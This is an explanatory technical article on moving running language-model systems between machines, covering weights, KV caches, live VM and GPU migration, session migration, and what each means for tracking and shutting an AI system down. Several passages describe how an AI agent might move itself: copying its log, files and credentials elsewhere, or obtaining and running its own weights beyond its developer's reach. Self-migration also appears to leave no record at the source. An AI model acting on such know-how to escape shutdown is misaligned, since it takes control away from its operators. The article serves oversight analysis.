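# Moving running AI systems between machines, and what this means for tracking them and shutting them down

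## What a running AI system consists of and what moving it means

In computing, migration means moving a running program from one machine to another so that it continues on the new machine and ends on the old one. Operating-system researchers had this working by the early 1980s. Data centre operators now do it routinely, to spread load or to empty a machine before switching it off. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and increasingly operate other software, run as programs in these data centres and are also migrated.

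A running AI system has several parts of very different sizes, and some can move to another machine while others stay, which is called partial migration. This matters to anyone who wants to locate a particular system or stop it, including operators and governments, who usually ask about the system as if it were one object in one place.

### The parts

A language model takes all the tokens so far (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the list, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

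A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once and has its own fast memory. Generating each new token takes billions of multiplications, and a GPU can do them quickly only if the model's numbers are already in that memory.

An orchestrator is software that assigns programs to hosts (physical machines) and restarts programs that fail. Operators specify how many working copies of a program they want, and the orchestrator starts new ones until that many are running.

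The largest part of the system is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They are set during training and do not change when the model is used. An instance is a loaded, working copy of the weights, and it may run on one host or several. One instance serves many sessions at once, each of them a conversation or task in progress. When a model of 13 billion weights runs on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the weights take up about 65% of the memory and the changing state of all the sessions together takes up close to 30%, according to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023).

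That changing state is mostly the KV cache. In each layer of the model, every token has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. A step called attention compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, weighted by how well the keys matched. Later steps never change the earlier keys and values, so the software stores them and computes only the new pair each time. The cache grows with every token. An entry depends on all the tokens before it, as Kwon and colleagues note, so the same word at another position has a different entry. It also depends on the weights that produced it, so a different model can't use it.

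The list of tokens grows at the same pace, but it is tiny, and it is enough to compute the whole cache again.

An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, has more parts. One is the harness, the program that calls the model, passes it results and carries out its commands. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as full of assumptions about what a model cannot do alone. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Such additions become outdated as models improve, so developers revise harnesses, though seldom in the middle of a task. A session that resumes under a different harness may well behave differently, even with the same weights and tokens.

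An agent's files change constantly as it works. Its credentials (the passwords and keys that open other services) change only when they expire or somebody replaces them. Where the files and credentials are kept is a design choice. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container (a sealed-off environment for one program) as the files and credentials. If the container fails, the run ends too. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, reports in its notes on Anthropic's design that the first version had this flaw and lost whole sessions. The replacement has a harness that stores nothing, a separate place where code runs, and a session log that the software only adds to. Any new harness can continue from the log.

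### How large the parts are and how long they take to send

For standard attention, the size of the KV cache follows from the shape of the model:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × model width × bytes per number

The 2 stands for key and value, and the width is how many numbers represent one token inside the model. LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model (anyone may download the weights) that Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and 2 bytes per number. That gives 2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 = 819,200 bytes, or about 0.8 MB per token. *vToken* (2026) gives the same calculation for a LLaMA model with these dimensions. At 4,000 tokens, about the longest session the model supports, the cache takes about 3.2 GB. *Llumnix* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure. The weights take 26 GB (13 billion numbers of 2 bytes each). The token list needs perhaps 4 bytes per token, or 16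 KB for the same session.

LLaMA-2-13B is an old model, used here only because the arithmetic is simple. Newer designs store far less per token. The simple formula assumes that every attention head, one of the parallel units that compare tokens in a layer, stores its own keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the general form, which replaces the width with the number of stored heads times the size of each. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers but stores only 8 heads of 128 numbers in each layer, which makes 327,680 bytes a token. That is less than half the figure for LLaMA-2-13B, though the model is five times as large. In Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model of 2026, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. *Minima-KV* (2026) puts that model's cache at 65,536 bytes a token, plus a separate fixed-size state for each session.

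The Chinese company DeepSeek has shrunk the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the V4 models' cache is about 2% of the size of a common baseline at a million tokens. Their open-weight successor is useful to compare with LLaMA-2-13B because both have 40 layers and a width of 5,120. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the successor has 552 billion weights in its main body and another 196 billion in lookup tables, and its main cache takes 890 bytes a token.

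The published configuration accounts for the 890 bytes per token. Only four of the 40 layers produce their own long-range cache, and most of the others reuse it. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, so each token adds 2.5 entries on average. Each entry holds 512 numbers at half a byte each, plus scaling factors and a small search index, for a total of 356 bytes. Multiplying 356 bytes by 2.5 gives 890. Each layer also has a small fixed-size cache for the last 128 tokens. The simple formula, at 2 bytes per number, gives a figure about 920 times as large.

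The table below divides these sizes by two link speeds: 64 Gb/s, the speed of the network on which Sun and colleagues tested their system, and 20 Mb/s, the upload speed of a home connection. It assumes one byte per number for the DeepSeek weights and leaves out the small fixed cache.

| What travels | Size | 64 Gb/s link | 20 Mb/s uplink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-13B, weights | 26 GB | 3.3 seconds | 2 hours 53 minutes |
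| LLaMA-2-13B, KV cache of 4,000 tokens | 3.2 GB | 0.4 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Token list, 4,000 tokens | 16 KB | 2 microseconds | 6 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, weights | 748 GB | 94 seconds | 3.5 days |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, KV cache of 4,000 tokens | 3.6 MB | 0.4 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds |

These times are lower bounds. Every message has some delay, which is much longer than the microseconds in the third row, and weights must still be loaded from the disk into the GPUs after they arrive. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) estimates that fetching the 130 GB of LLaMA-2-70B from cloud storage over a fast network takes at least 26 seconds, and reports that loading the model into eight GPUs with standard software takes 84 seconds. The paper's own loader was about eight times as fast in a test, so much of the loading time is avoidable.

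If the weights are already at the destination, though, the old host can send the token list instead of the cache, and the new host can compute the cache from it. Fu and colleagues built their system this way. They put a session's tokens at tens to hundreds of kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for the cache. They estimate that rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about as long as generating 100 new ones. A list of a million tokens is only 4 MB, which a home connection can upload in under two seconds. An agent's files must also be sent, and they can be any size.

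Between the two models in the table, the weights grew 29-fold while the cache per token shrank to almost nothing. The weights were already the hard part to move and are now harder, while sessions have become very small. Someone monitoring a network for large transfers therefore has a fair chance of noticing a modern model's weights being moved, but almost no chance of noticing a session.

### Migration, copying, restart and failover

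People use "moving" for four different events, which differ in whether the old instance ends and whether the new instance has the old one's state.

| Event | Does the old one end? | Does the new one have its state? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Migration | Yes, once the new one is ready | Yes |
| Copying | No | Yes for a duplicated session, no for a fresh instance |
| Restart | Yes | No, or only up to the last checkpoint (saved state) |
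| Failover | Yes, because it failed | Only what somebody had stored elsewhere |

Migration and copying are more alike than the table makes them look, because computers move data by copying it and then deleting the original in a separate step. In the system of Sun and colleagues, the source frees its part of the memory only after the last piece of the cache has reached the destination. If the deletion fails or somebody leaves it out, the system has been copied rather than moved. Detecting this requires inspecting the source, since the destination looks the same in both cases.

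An ordinary orchestrator restarts programs rather than moving them. In Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, the smallest unit of running software is a pod. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* documentation, a pod never moves to another machine. Kubernetes deletes it, and a near-identical pod may take its place. The replacement can have the same name but gets a new identifier, so a list of names would not show that one program had ended and another had started.

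With failover, what can be recovered depends on what was stored outside the failed machine. Anthropic's first design lost the session when its container failed. In the second design, the log survives if the harness crashes, so the session can continue.

State can also survive in part. DeepSeek's software sometimes rebuilds the short-range part of the cache from only the last 128 tokens. The result is approximate, and what the model computes afterwards depends slightly on where the rebuilding began, though DeepSeek found a negligible effect on quality in its own tests. A session that resumes this way is not strictly identical to one that never paused, even if it stays on the same machine. Requiring a perfect copy of the state would therefore exclude much normal operation, so "has its state" has to mean having enough state to continue the task.

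### Who starts the move

The simplest case is a move started by the operator. For example, staff who want to repair a host order its work moved to other machines. They control both the source and the destination and can record the move.

More often nobody gives an order. In *Llumnix* a central scheduler compares the load on the instances every so often and pairs the fullest with the emptiest. Software on the full instance then picks which sessions to send. The operator wrote the rules and can log the results, but no person decides on, or even sees, the single move. (How a session travels without a noticeable pause is a matter of its own.)

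DeepSeek publishes the weights of V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and anyone who downloads them can start an instance on large enough hardware. A thief who takes unpublished weights can do the same. Both are copying by the test above, since the developer's own instances keep running. The weights alone don't include any sessions, so neither person gets the conversations, agents' files or credentials.

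Finally, the AI system itself might initiate a move, though the same name is used for two different acts. In the first, the agent copies its light parts (the log, files, credentials and harness) to another machine and keeps calling the same model over the network. Many designs already place nearly everything this requires next to the agent. The weights stay where they are, so the company running them can still end the session by refusing the calls. In the second, the agent obtains the weights and runs them elsewhere, which requires access to the weight files, a way to send hundreds of gigabytes, and GPUs to load them on. The company can then no longer stop the system by refusing calls.

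The two papers on moving sessions show that sessions can move quickly and automatically. They are weak evidence here because in both systems a scheduler outside the model makes the decision to move a session, and the model has no part in it.

### Tracking and stopping at four levels

"Where is it running?" and "turn it off" have different answers depending on what "it" covers.

For a session, tracking means knowing which instance is working on the conversation now. The scheduler has that information, though it may be out of date within seconds. Stopping a session means ending its computation, which is easy to undo as long as the tokens exist somewhere. DeepSeek's service keeps the long-range part of the cache on disk for at least 72 hours so that users can resume a conversation.

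Tracking an instance means knowing which host or hosts have that loaded copy of the model in memory. Stopping an instance frees its GPUs but need not stop the sessions running on it. In *Llumnix*, when an instance is about to shut down, the software adds a fake request of infinite size to it. This makes the instance look overloaded, so the ordinary load balancing moves all its sessions to other instances, where they continue. A company with paying customers wants this result, but an official who ordered the shutdown to stop one of those sessions would be surprised to find it still running.

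A deployment is all the instances of a model that one operator runs, together with the orchestrator's instructions to keep them running. Tracking a deployment means having a complete list of its instances and where they run. To stop it, the operator has to change the instructions as well as end the instances, because otherwise the orchestrator will detect a shortage and start new ones. One organisation has the power to do all of this, though it may be difficult in practice.

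The widest level is every copy of the weights, including backups, copies at partner companies, and copies people have taken or downloaded. The developer may not know how many exist. For an open-weight model it cannot know, because anyone who has the files can pass them on without telling anybody. If the developer shuts down its own deployment of such a model, copies running elsewhere keep running.

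## Moving a whole running program to another machine

An operator can move a running program without understanding it, by copying all of its memory to another machine and resuming it there. The operator usually moves a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical host with others. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, works underneath the operating system, so it can copy the memory as plain 4 KB pages without help from the programs inside.

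*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) showed that a running virtual machine could be moved with a pause too short for users to notice. Live migration has since become a standard feature of hypervisors, according to *The Noble Art of Live VM Migration* (Svärd, Walsh and colleagues), and most later work refines the 2005 method. The single-process migration of the 1980s was used very little in practice, partly because a process that moved alone still depended on its old machine. In the Sprite operating system, for instance, some requests went back to the home machine, and the process could fail if that machine was down. A virtual machine takes its operating system along, so the operator can switch off the old host afterwards.

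### Copying memory while the program changes it

The simplest method is stop-and-copy. The hypervisor halts the virtual machine, sends all its memory, and starts it at the destination. The downtime is the memory size divided by the link speed. Clark and colleagues give a downtime of 32 seconds for a machine with 512 MB on a 128 Mbit/s link. Links are much faster now, but programs also use more memory. Sending 80 GB, the memory of one NVIDIA H100 GPU, takes 6.4 seconds at 12.5 GB/s.

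In post-copy, the hypervisor halts the virtual machine, sends only the state needed to resume it, and starts it at the destination. Whenever the program touches a page that has not arrived, it waits while the hypervisor fetches that page from the old host. The initial pause is very short, and each page crosses the network only once. But the program runs badly until most of its pages have arrived, and until the last one arrives, the failure of either host will crash it. Clark and colleagues rejected post-copy for both reasons.

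They chose pre-copy, which sends the memory while the program is still running. The program keeps changing pages that have already been sent, so the hypervisor sends those again in another round, then the pages that changed during that round, and so on. When few pages remain to be sent, it pauses the virtual machine, sends the rest and resumes the virtual machine at the destination.

Whether this works depends on how fast the program changes its memory. Call that rate D. Round 0 sends everything and takes M/B seconds. In that time the program changes D × M/B of its memory, and round 1 has to send this amount. Every later round is again D/B times the size of the one before it:

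data sent in round i = M × (D/B)^i

The rounds shrink if D is below B. Otherwise they never shrink, and the operator gains nothing by copying before the halt.

Suppose M is 80 GB, B is 12.5 GB/s and D is 2.5 GB/s, so that D/B is 0.2.

| Round | Data sent | Time | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 GB | 6.4 s | running |
| 1 | 16 GB | 1.28 s | running |
| 2 | 3.2 GB | 0.256 s | running |
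| Last | 0.64 GB | 0.051 s | halted |

The three live rounds take about 7.9 seconds, and then the program stops for about 0.05 seconds. The network carries about 100 GB instead of 80 GB. With D at 10 GB/s, three live rounds would take 15.6 seconds and leave 41 GB to copy during a 3.3-second pause.

Clark and colleagues measured real pauses between two identical servers on gigabit Ethernet.

| Program | Memory of the virtual machine | Downtime |
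| --- | --- | --- |
| Quake 3 game server with six players | 64 MB | 60 ms |
| Web server sending one file repeatedly | 800 MB | 165 ms |
| SPECweb99, a heavier web benchmark | 800 MB | 210 ms |
| Test program writing constantly to 256 MB | 512 MB | 3.5 s |

The players did not notice the move. The SPECweb99 run departs from the formula. Its first round sent 676.8 MB, the second 126.7 MB and the third 39.0 MB. The second round was 19% of the first, but the third was 31% of the second, although the software was still sending at its low initial rate. This is probably because a page needs resending only once after a round, however many times the program rewrote it during that round, so a long round understates how often the program rewrites its memory. Shorter rounds expose a core of pages that the program rewrites constantly, which Clark and colleagues named the writable working set. More rounds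 can't remove this core, and it sets a lower limit on the pause.

In the last test the core was half of the machine's memory. The migration software raised its transfer rate to 500 Mbit/s but still could not catch up, so it halted the machine. In a separate experiment the researchers slowed the program down instead, using a monitor inside the operating system that suspended any process after 40 writes to protected pages. This let the copying catch up, but a suspended process does no work, so users may well notice.

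A virtual machine also has a network address and a disk. In the Cambridge system the machine kept its address, and after the move it sent a message on the local network to redirect traffic for that address to the new host. The disk stayed on a storage server that both hosts could reach. Both solutions depend on the hosts being in the same data centre, and the 2005 system did not support moves over longer distances.

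The two hosts also have to agree on when the program has moved. When the last round ends, each has a complete, halted copy, and the one on the old host still counts as the original. The old host may discard its copy only after the new host confirms that everything arrived. If the move fails before then, the program resumes on the old host, so cutting power to the new host during a pre-copy move doesn't stop the program.

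### Why GPUs are harder to move

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a widely used tool that saves a running Linux process to files so it can resume later or on another machine. It saves the process's memory, open files and network connections. But CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing* explains that a GPU's memory and its queues of pending work lie outside a process's normal memory, so CRIU needs a separate plugin for each chip maker.

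A program sends the GPU small programs (kernels) and continues without waiting for the results, so at any moment some kernels are half finished. Copying the GPU's memory misses the part of their state held in registers, which other software can't directly access on most GPUs. The usual solution is to block new work and wait for the running kernels to finish before copying the memory.

The program also refers to everything on the GPU by addresses and handles that the driver assigned. These work on another machine only if the software there recreates the same ones, which is harder because NVIDIA's driver is closed source. If a model runs on several GPUs, they exchange data constantly, so they must all stop at a point where every message sent has been received.

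Another problem with pre-copy is that GPUs don't mark the pages a program writes to, as Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PHOENIXOS*. An ordinary processor does mark them, and the hypervisor uses those marks to identify which pages to send again.

### Replaying calls, or saving through the driver

Developers first worked around the closed driver by putting a library between it and the program to log every call. To restore the program, the software opens a new connection to a GPU and replays the log.

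Microsoft's Singularity, a scheduler for shared GPU clusters that Shukla and colleagues described in 2022, is the best-known system of this kind. The operator of such a cluster wants to move customers' training jobs to use the machines better, and has to do it without knowing what the jobs contain. In Singularity, a separate process called the device proxy handled all contact with the GPU and kept the log. For a job with several processes, though, Singularity relied on a hint from the user about when all of them could safely pause, and Wei and colleagues do the same. They also cite a Microsoft report that more than 3.9% of GPU users had quality problems because of stalls during migration, so customers did notice some of these moves.

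Interception slows a program even when nobody is moving it, because every call takes a detour. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-source tool called Cricket on a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and reports that the overhead grew exponentially with the number of passes through the training data. This is hard to believe, because every pass makes the same calls, so the total overhead should grow linearly. A network this small also spends much of its time on calls and little on arithmetic, so it is close to a worst case for interception.

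Their other objections apply to large models as well. Cricket works only if developers rebuild frameworks such as PyTorch from source. A replay can also end in a slightly different state, because floating-point sums depend on the order in which parallel operations finish.

CRIUgpu avoids interception by using functions that NVIDIA and AMD have added to their drivers. On an NVIDIA GPU, it works as follows:

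1. The driver blocks new GPU calls and waits for the active ones to end. If this takes more than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu gives up and lets the program continue.
2. The driver copies the GPU's memory into the host's main memory and releases the GPU.
3. The program now looks like any other Linux process, and CRIU saves it to files.
4. On restoring, CRIU recreates the process, the driver puts the data back at the same GPU addresses, and the program's calls go through again.

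The program runs at full speed the rest of the time. Saving and restoring is slow, however. Stoyanov and colleagues measured these times for training jobs on a single GPU:

| Model | GPU | GPU memory in use | Save | Restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | H100 | 54 GB | 77 s | 39 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | A100 | 54 GB | 146 s | 99 s |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | H100 | 58 GB | 89 s | 43 s |
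| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | A100 | 58 GB | 131 s | 145 s |

The A100 server also had fewer processor cores and less main memory than the H100 server, so the table does not isolate the difference between the two chips. Saving took proportionally longer with more GPUs. A small GPT-2 model took 13 seconds to save on one A100 and 55 seconds on four, because each GPU held its own copy of the model.

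Much of this time was spent writing the memory to storage, which took 47 of the 77 seconds in the first row on servers with hard disks. An operator who sends the data straight to another host could avoid most of this delay. But the driver is also slow, taking 28 seconds to move GPT-2 XL's state into main memory, or about 2 GB/s. Wei and colleagues likewise found that NVIDIA's tool cannot use the full speed of the connection between GPU and processor.

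CRIUgpu also requires the destination to have the same number and type of GPUs as the original machine. A program saved on four A100s cannot resume on a server with eight A100s, or on one with four GPUs of another type. Moving a model to a different type of chip takes other methods. When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote their paper, NVIDIA's tool could not save programs that used NCCL, the library through which GPUs on different servers usually exchange data, so it could not save any model too large for one server.

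### Saving while the GPU goes on working

PhoenixOS, a system by Wei and colleagues, brings pre-copy to GPUs. This requires tracking which parts of GPU memory have changed, which PhoenixOS does by intercepting the program's kernel launches. Each launch passes a list of arguments, some of which are memory addresses. PhoenixOS looks up which blocks of memory these addresses point into, then treats all of those blocks as ones the kernel will write to, except where the kernel's declaration rules this out.

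This prediction can be wrong, so during a save PhoenixOS runs an altered version of the kernel that checks every write against it. If the kernel writes somewhere unexpected, PhoenixOS adds that block to the list for resending. The researchers also tried the method on 804 kernels beyond the applications in their main tests, and the prediction failed for one, which came from an old supercomputing benchmark.

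To migrate a program, PhoenixOS briefly halts it so that running kernels can finish, then resumes it and copies all the data from the old GPUs directly to the new ones while the program runs. Then it halts the program again and resends the blocks that have changed. This is pre-copy with a single live round. Wei and colleagues tested it on servers with NVIDIA A800 GPUs and a 100 Gb/s network link for each GPU. For comparison, they wrote their own version of Singularity, which stops the program for the whole copy, so its figures are weak evidence of how Microsoft's original performs.

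| Job | Downtime, own version of Singularity | Downtime, PhoenixOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B, answering requests | 9.8 s | 2.3 s |
| Llama-2-13B, training | 10.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Llama model with 70 billion weights, answering requests | 12.35 s | 3.7 s |

The checks slow the program by 1–12%, but only while PhoenixOS is saving or restoring.

A pause of 2 to 4 seconds is still long compared with the 0.05 seconds of the worked example. For the 70-billion-weight model, PhoenixOS had to resend 27 GB per GPU after the live round, which is surprising because the weights do not change when a model is only answering requests. PhoenixOS treats a whole block as changed if a kernel writes to any part of it, and the KV cache may sit in a few large blocks, which could explain some of the 27 GB. PhoenixOS had to resend 50 GB when it copied main memory and GPU memory without coordination. Copying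 main memory first reduced this, because the GPU had less time to change data that had already been sent.

Training ought to be harder, because every step rewrites the weights. The Llama-2-13B training job had 72 GB of GPU data and took 6.9 seconds per step. If a step rewrites most of that data, D averages about 10 GB/s, which is close to the link's 12.5 GB/s. But for most of a step the program changes only intermediate results, and it updates the weights at the end. Wei and colleagues found that saving at the start of a step disturbed training much less than saving at the end.

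PhoenixOS can also resume a program before all its data is back on the GPU, fetching whichever block the next kernel needs. This approach, known as post-copy, works well for language models because they use their layers in a fixed order. Preparing a GPU to accept a program normally takes about 3.1 seconds, so PhoenixOS keeps a pool of connections ready. With both techniques, a saved Llama-2-13B program can start on a server in 0.62 seconds.

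*GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer system, GCR. The paper reports that GCR takes 72.1% less time to save a program than NVIDIA's tool and 63.6% less than PhoenixOS, and slows normal work by less than 1%. GCR can also save only what has changed since the last checkpoint, which makes the checkpoints 86.6% smaller.

Their restore times are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. GCR took 54.2% less time to restore than NVIDIA's tool and 87.1% less than PhoenixOS. If both figures refer to the same jobs, PhoenixOS took about three and a half times as long as NVIDIA's tool. But Wei and colleagues found that PhoenixOS started saved programs 24 times as fast as NVIDIA's tool on average. The teams may have used different driver versions, or Zeng and colleagues may have timed the full restore, whereas Wei and colleagues timed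 how soon the program finished its first task. The results suggest that pauses of a few seconds are achievable for models that fit on one server, but the ranking of the systems is much less certain because each team measured its own system against a rival's.

### What companies use it for

Stoyanov and colleagues name two companies, MemVerge and Modal, that use the driver-based method in production. Much of the commercial interest is in starting programs quickly. Every time a model server starts, it has to load the same libraries, put the same weights on the GPU and compile the same kernels before it can answer a request. Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* describes doing this once, saving the result, and restoring it whenever demand rises.

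Saving a running program to a file is a form of copying, since one file can start any number of instances. The file is also a dormant copy of the model, which does not appear in a count of running instances. If the operator saves the program after users have connected, the file also contains their sessions and any passwords that were in memory.

When a host with GPUs needs repair, a cloud provider can move the customer's virtual machine live or restart it elsewhere, which loses any work since the last checkpoint. Tools for moving GPU programs exist, but a provider may not use them for maintenance, so the customer has to check the provider's maintenance terms. A live move with a tool like CRIUgpu would also require the provider to keep a matching set of GPUs free, which is expensive. A provider that runs the model itself can move just the sessions, so it seldom needs to move the whole program.

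### Who can tell that a program has moved

Clark and colleagues presented it as an advantage that the customer doesn't have to give the operator a login and the operator doesn't have to know what is running. After a move, the programs have the same memory, open connections and network address as before. The operating system inside the virtual machine suspends itself when the hypervisor signals it to, and afterwards restarts its device drivers and corrects its clock, but the programs running on it need no warning. They might detect a gap of 60 milliseconds, or of several seconds if a GPU is involved, but many other things cause such gaps.

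A program's own logs are therefore poor evidence of where it has run, and so are a language model's answers about its location. The reliable record is in the logs of the hypervisor, the migration tool or the scheduler that ordered the move, if the operator keeps them. An outsider who follows the network address would see no change either, because only machines on the same local network receive the announcement that the address has a new host.

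This also affects how to word a shutdown order. If the order names a physical host, the program may have moved to another host by the time someone carries out the order. An order that names the virtual machine still applies after a move, but only the operator of the hypervisors can find the virtual machine and shut it down.

Clark and colleagues also built a version that is an exception to the rule about records. In it, the operating system moves itself, without any change to the hypervisor or the management software on the old host. This version is harder to build because the system has to keep running to send its own final state. The researchers solved this by stopping all activity except the migration code and putting late changes into a separate buffer. After such a move, the old host's management software may have no record of it. The best evidence is at the destination, where a small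 program has to accept the request and create an empty virtual machine.

The researchers wrote that code into the operating system themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that an AI agent could do the same. An agent usually runs as an ordinary program in a container, with no control over the operating system. Saving a GPU program also requires special system privileges. AMD's driver, for example, rejects requests from processes that lack them. Even an agent with those privileges would need a destination with matching GPUs and software set up to receive it.

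## Moving a session in progress

A company that runs a language model for many users normally has several instances with the same weights loaded. To reduce the load on one instance, the company can move individual sessions to another without moving the program itself. It sends the other instance either each session's KV cache or the tokens needed to recompute it.

Operators want to move sessions in progress because nobody can predict how long an answer will be. The cache grows with every token, so an instance that had enough memory when a session started can run out later. The software then has to evict some sessions and rebuild their caches once there is room. Sun and colleagues measured the effect on an NVIDIA A10 GPU running LLaMA-7B. The sessions filled 62% of the memory on average, yet the software evicted 8% of them. One of the worst-hit sessions lost 50 seconds because the software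 evicted it twice. Other instances may have free memory then, but the session can't use it without migration.

### Copying the cache while the model keeps writing

Llumnix, the system that Sun and colleagues built at Alibaba, borrows pre-copy from virtual machines. The job is easier here. A program may rewrite any page of its memory, whereas the KV cache only grows at its end, so Llumnix doesn't have to track changes and never sends the same data twice. It works as follows:

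1. The old instance asks the new one to reserve memory for all the blocks of cache that exist so far. If the new instance has no room, the move ends here and the session stays.
2. The old instance copies these blocks and meanwhile keeps generating tokens for the session.
3. The old instance checks that the session is still running. If the answer is finished, or the software has evicted the session, the new instance releases the memory it reserved.
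4. The two instances repeat these steps for the blocks that the session added during the copying. There are far fewer of them, so this stage is much shorter.
5. When almost nothing remains, the old instance takes the session out of its batch, copies the last block, frees its own memory and signals the new instance to continue.

If either instance fails along the way, the other cancels the move.

The stages shrink quickly. LLaMA-30B, for example, has 60 layers and a width of 6,656, so its cache takes 1.6 MB per token. A session of 8,192 tokens has 13.1 GB of cache, which takes at least 1.6 seconds to send at 64 Gb/s. The model generates a token about every 65 ms in this setting, so it adds about 25 tokens, or 40 MB of cache, during the copying. Sending that takes 5 ms, which is less than the time to generate one token, so the second stage can be the last.

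Sun and colleagues found the same in a test on 16 A10 GPUs in four machines with 64 Gb/s links, running LLaMA-7B on one GPU and LLaMA-30B on four. At every session length, two stages were enough and the pause was roughly 20–30 ms. Sending the data takes only a few milliseconds, so much of the pause is probably due to coordination and to routing the data through main memory. Other sessions on the two instances slowed by at most 1%. Stopping the session and rebuilding its cache from 8,192 tokens instead paused LLaMA-30B for 3.5 seconds.

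They tested the benefit to a whole service only with the smaller model, on 16 instances and with artificial request arrival times. They compared their system with INFaaS++, their own improved version of an existing scheduler, which sends each new request to the least loaded instance and never moves it. The table gives the largest improvements.

| Delay | Request lengths from ChatGPT conversations | Artificial request lengths |
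| --- | --- | --- |
| First token, average | 2.2 times shorter | 7.7 times shorter |
| First token, 99th percentile | 5.5 times shorter | 14.8 times shorter |
| Later tokens, 99th percentile | 1.3 times shorter | 2 times shorter |

The artificial workloads contain more very long requests, which are the most likely to wait for a large free space on a single instance. Llumnix clears such a space by moving other sessions away. Gains for a service with ordinary chat traffic should be closer to those in the middle column.

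Llumnix's often-quoted cost saving of 36% is the reduction in instances when both systems were tuned to a 99th-percentile wait of about 5 seconds for the first token. When both used the same rules for adding and removing instances, Llumnix saved at most 16–18%, though it was also much faster.

The design has a side effect on tracking. The central scheduler has no list of which session is where. It receives only one number from each instance, called freeness:

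F = (M − V) / B

M is the instance's memory, V is the memory its sessions take up (with some extra for waiting and high-priority ones), and B is the number of sessions in the batch. Every session needs room for one more token at each step, so F indicates how many more steps the instance can run before it is full. The scheduler pairs instances by F, and the software on the full instance sends short, low-priority sessions first. Users connect to a front end that stays in place and passes on the tokens from whichever instance is generating them. An operator looking for a particular session therefore has to check the front end or the instances.

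### Sending the tokens and rebuilding the cache

ServerlessLLM, a system by Fu and colleagues for companies that host many models on few GPUs, moves sessions so that new requests can start sooner. Suppose a user requests model B, but the only server with B's weights in main memory is using its GPU for a session on model A. The company could make the new user wait, or load B from a slower disk on another server. ServerlessLLM instead loads A on the other server, moves the running session there, and starts B where its weights already are.

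The session moves as tokens, over several rounds. While the new host rebuilds the cache, the old one keeps generating. Rebuilding is about ten times as fast as generating, so each round leaves about a tenth as many tokens to process as the one before. With a session of 1,000 tokens, the old host generates about 100 more during the first round, 10 during the second and one during the third. When the gap is small enough, the old host stops generating and sends the full list of tokens to the request router, the program that forwards users' requests. The router replaces the old host's address with the new host's in its table and sends the new host the tokens. If the new host fails before this point, the old one continues the session.

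The scheduler has to estimate beforehand how long a move will take, using the formula a × (tokens in the prompt + tokens generated so far) + b, where a and b are constants for each model. To avoid querying every server constantly, it estimates the number of generated tokens by dividing the session's running time by the average time per token.

Fu and colleagues tested this on four servers with four A40 GPUs each. In one workload, the system made 114 moves for 513 requests. A rival method, which interrupts sessions instead of moving them, made only 40 interruptions, but its 99th-percentile delay was twice as long. Moves can evidently be very frequent when they add little overhead.

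### When copying is faster and when rebuilding is

Suppose a session has n tokens and its cache takes up c bytes per token. The link carries B bytes a second, and the new host can rebuild the cache at p tokens a second.

copying time = n × c / B

rebuilding time = n / p

Copying is faster if B is greater than c × p. The length of the session cancels out, at least roughly. (Rebuilding slows down somewhat for very long sessions, and both methods have fixed delays.)

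Rebuilding works better over the slow links between mobile base stations. *Pallas* (Ding, Liu and Xu, 2026) studies models that run on GPUs at the base stations and measures both methods with Qwen3-32B. The table compares its result with the LLaMA-30B session above.

| | LLaMA-30B in a data centre | Qwen3-32B between base stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session length | 8,192 tokens | about 4,000 tokens |
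| Cache per token | 1.6 MB | 0.26 MB |
| Link | 64 Gb/s | 300 Mb/s |
| Copying | 1.6 s (calculated minimum) | 29 s (measured) |
| Rebuilding | 3.5 s (measured) | 2.1 s (measured) |
| Link speed at which the two are equal | 30 Gb/s | 4 Gb/s |

The rule also explains why two research teams chose opposite methods in the same year. Fu and colleagues chose rebuilding, which they write is generally much faster than sending the cache. This was true on their servers' 10 Gb/s links, where the LLaMA-30B session would take 10.5 seconds to copy. Sun and colleagues sent the cache over a faster network, where rebuilding did not have this advantage.

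With newer models, copying the cache is more often faster than rebuilding it from the token list. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache takes up 890 bytes per token. If the new host can rebuild 10,000 tokens a second (an assumed figure), the two methods take the same time over a 71 Mb/s link, and nearly every link between servers is faster than that. Rebuilding a session of a million tokens at the assumed rate would take 100 seconds, while copying its cache over a 10 Gb/s link would take less than a second. Token lists remain useful when the old host has failed and its cache is lost, or when the new host runs a different model.

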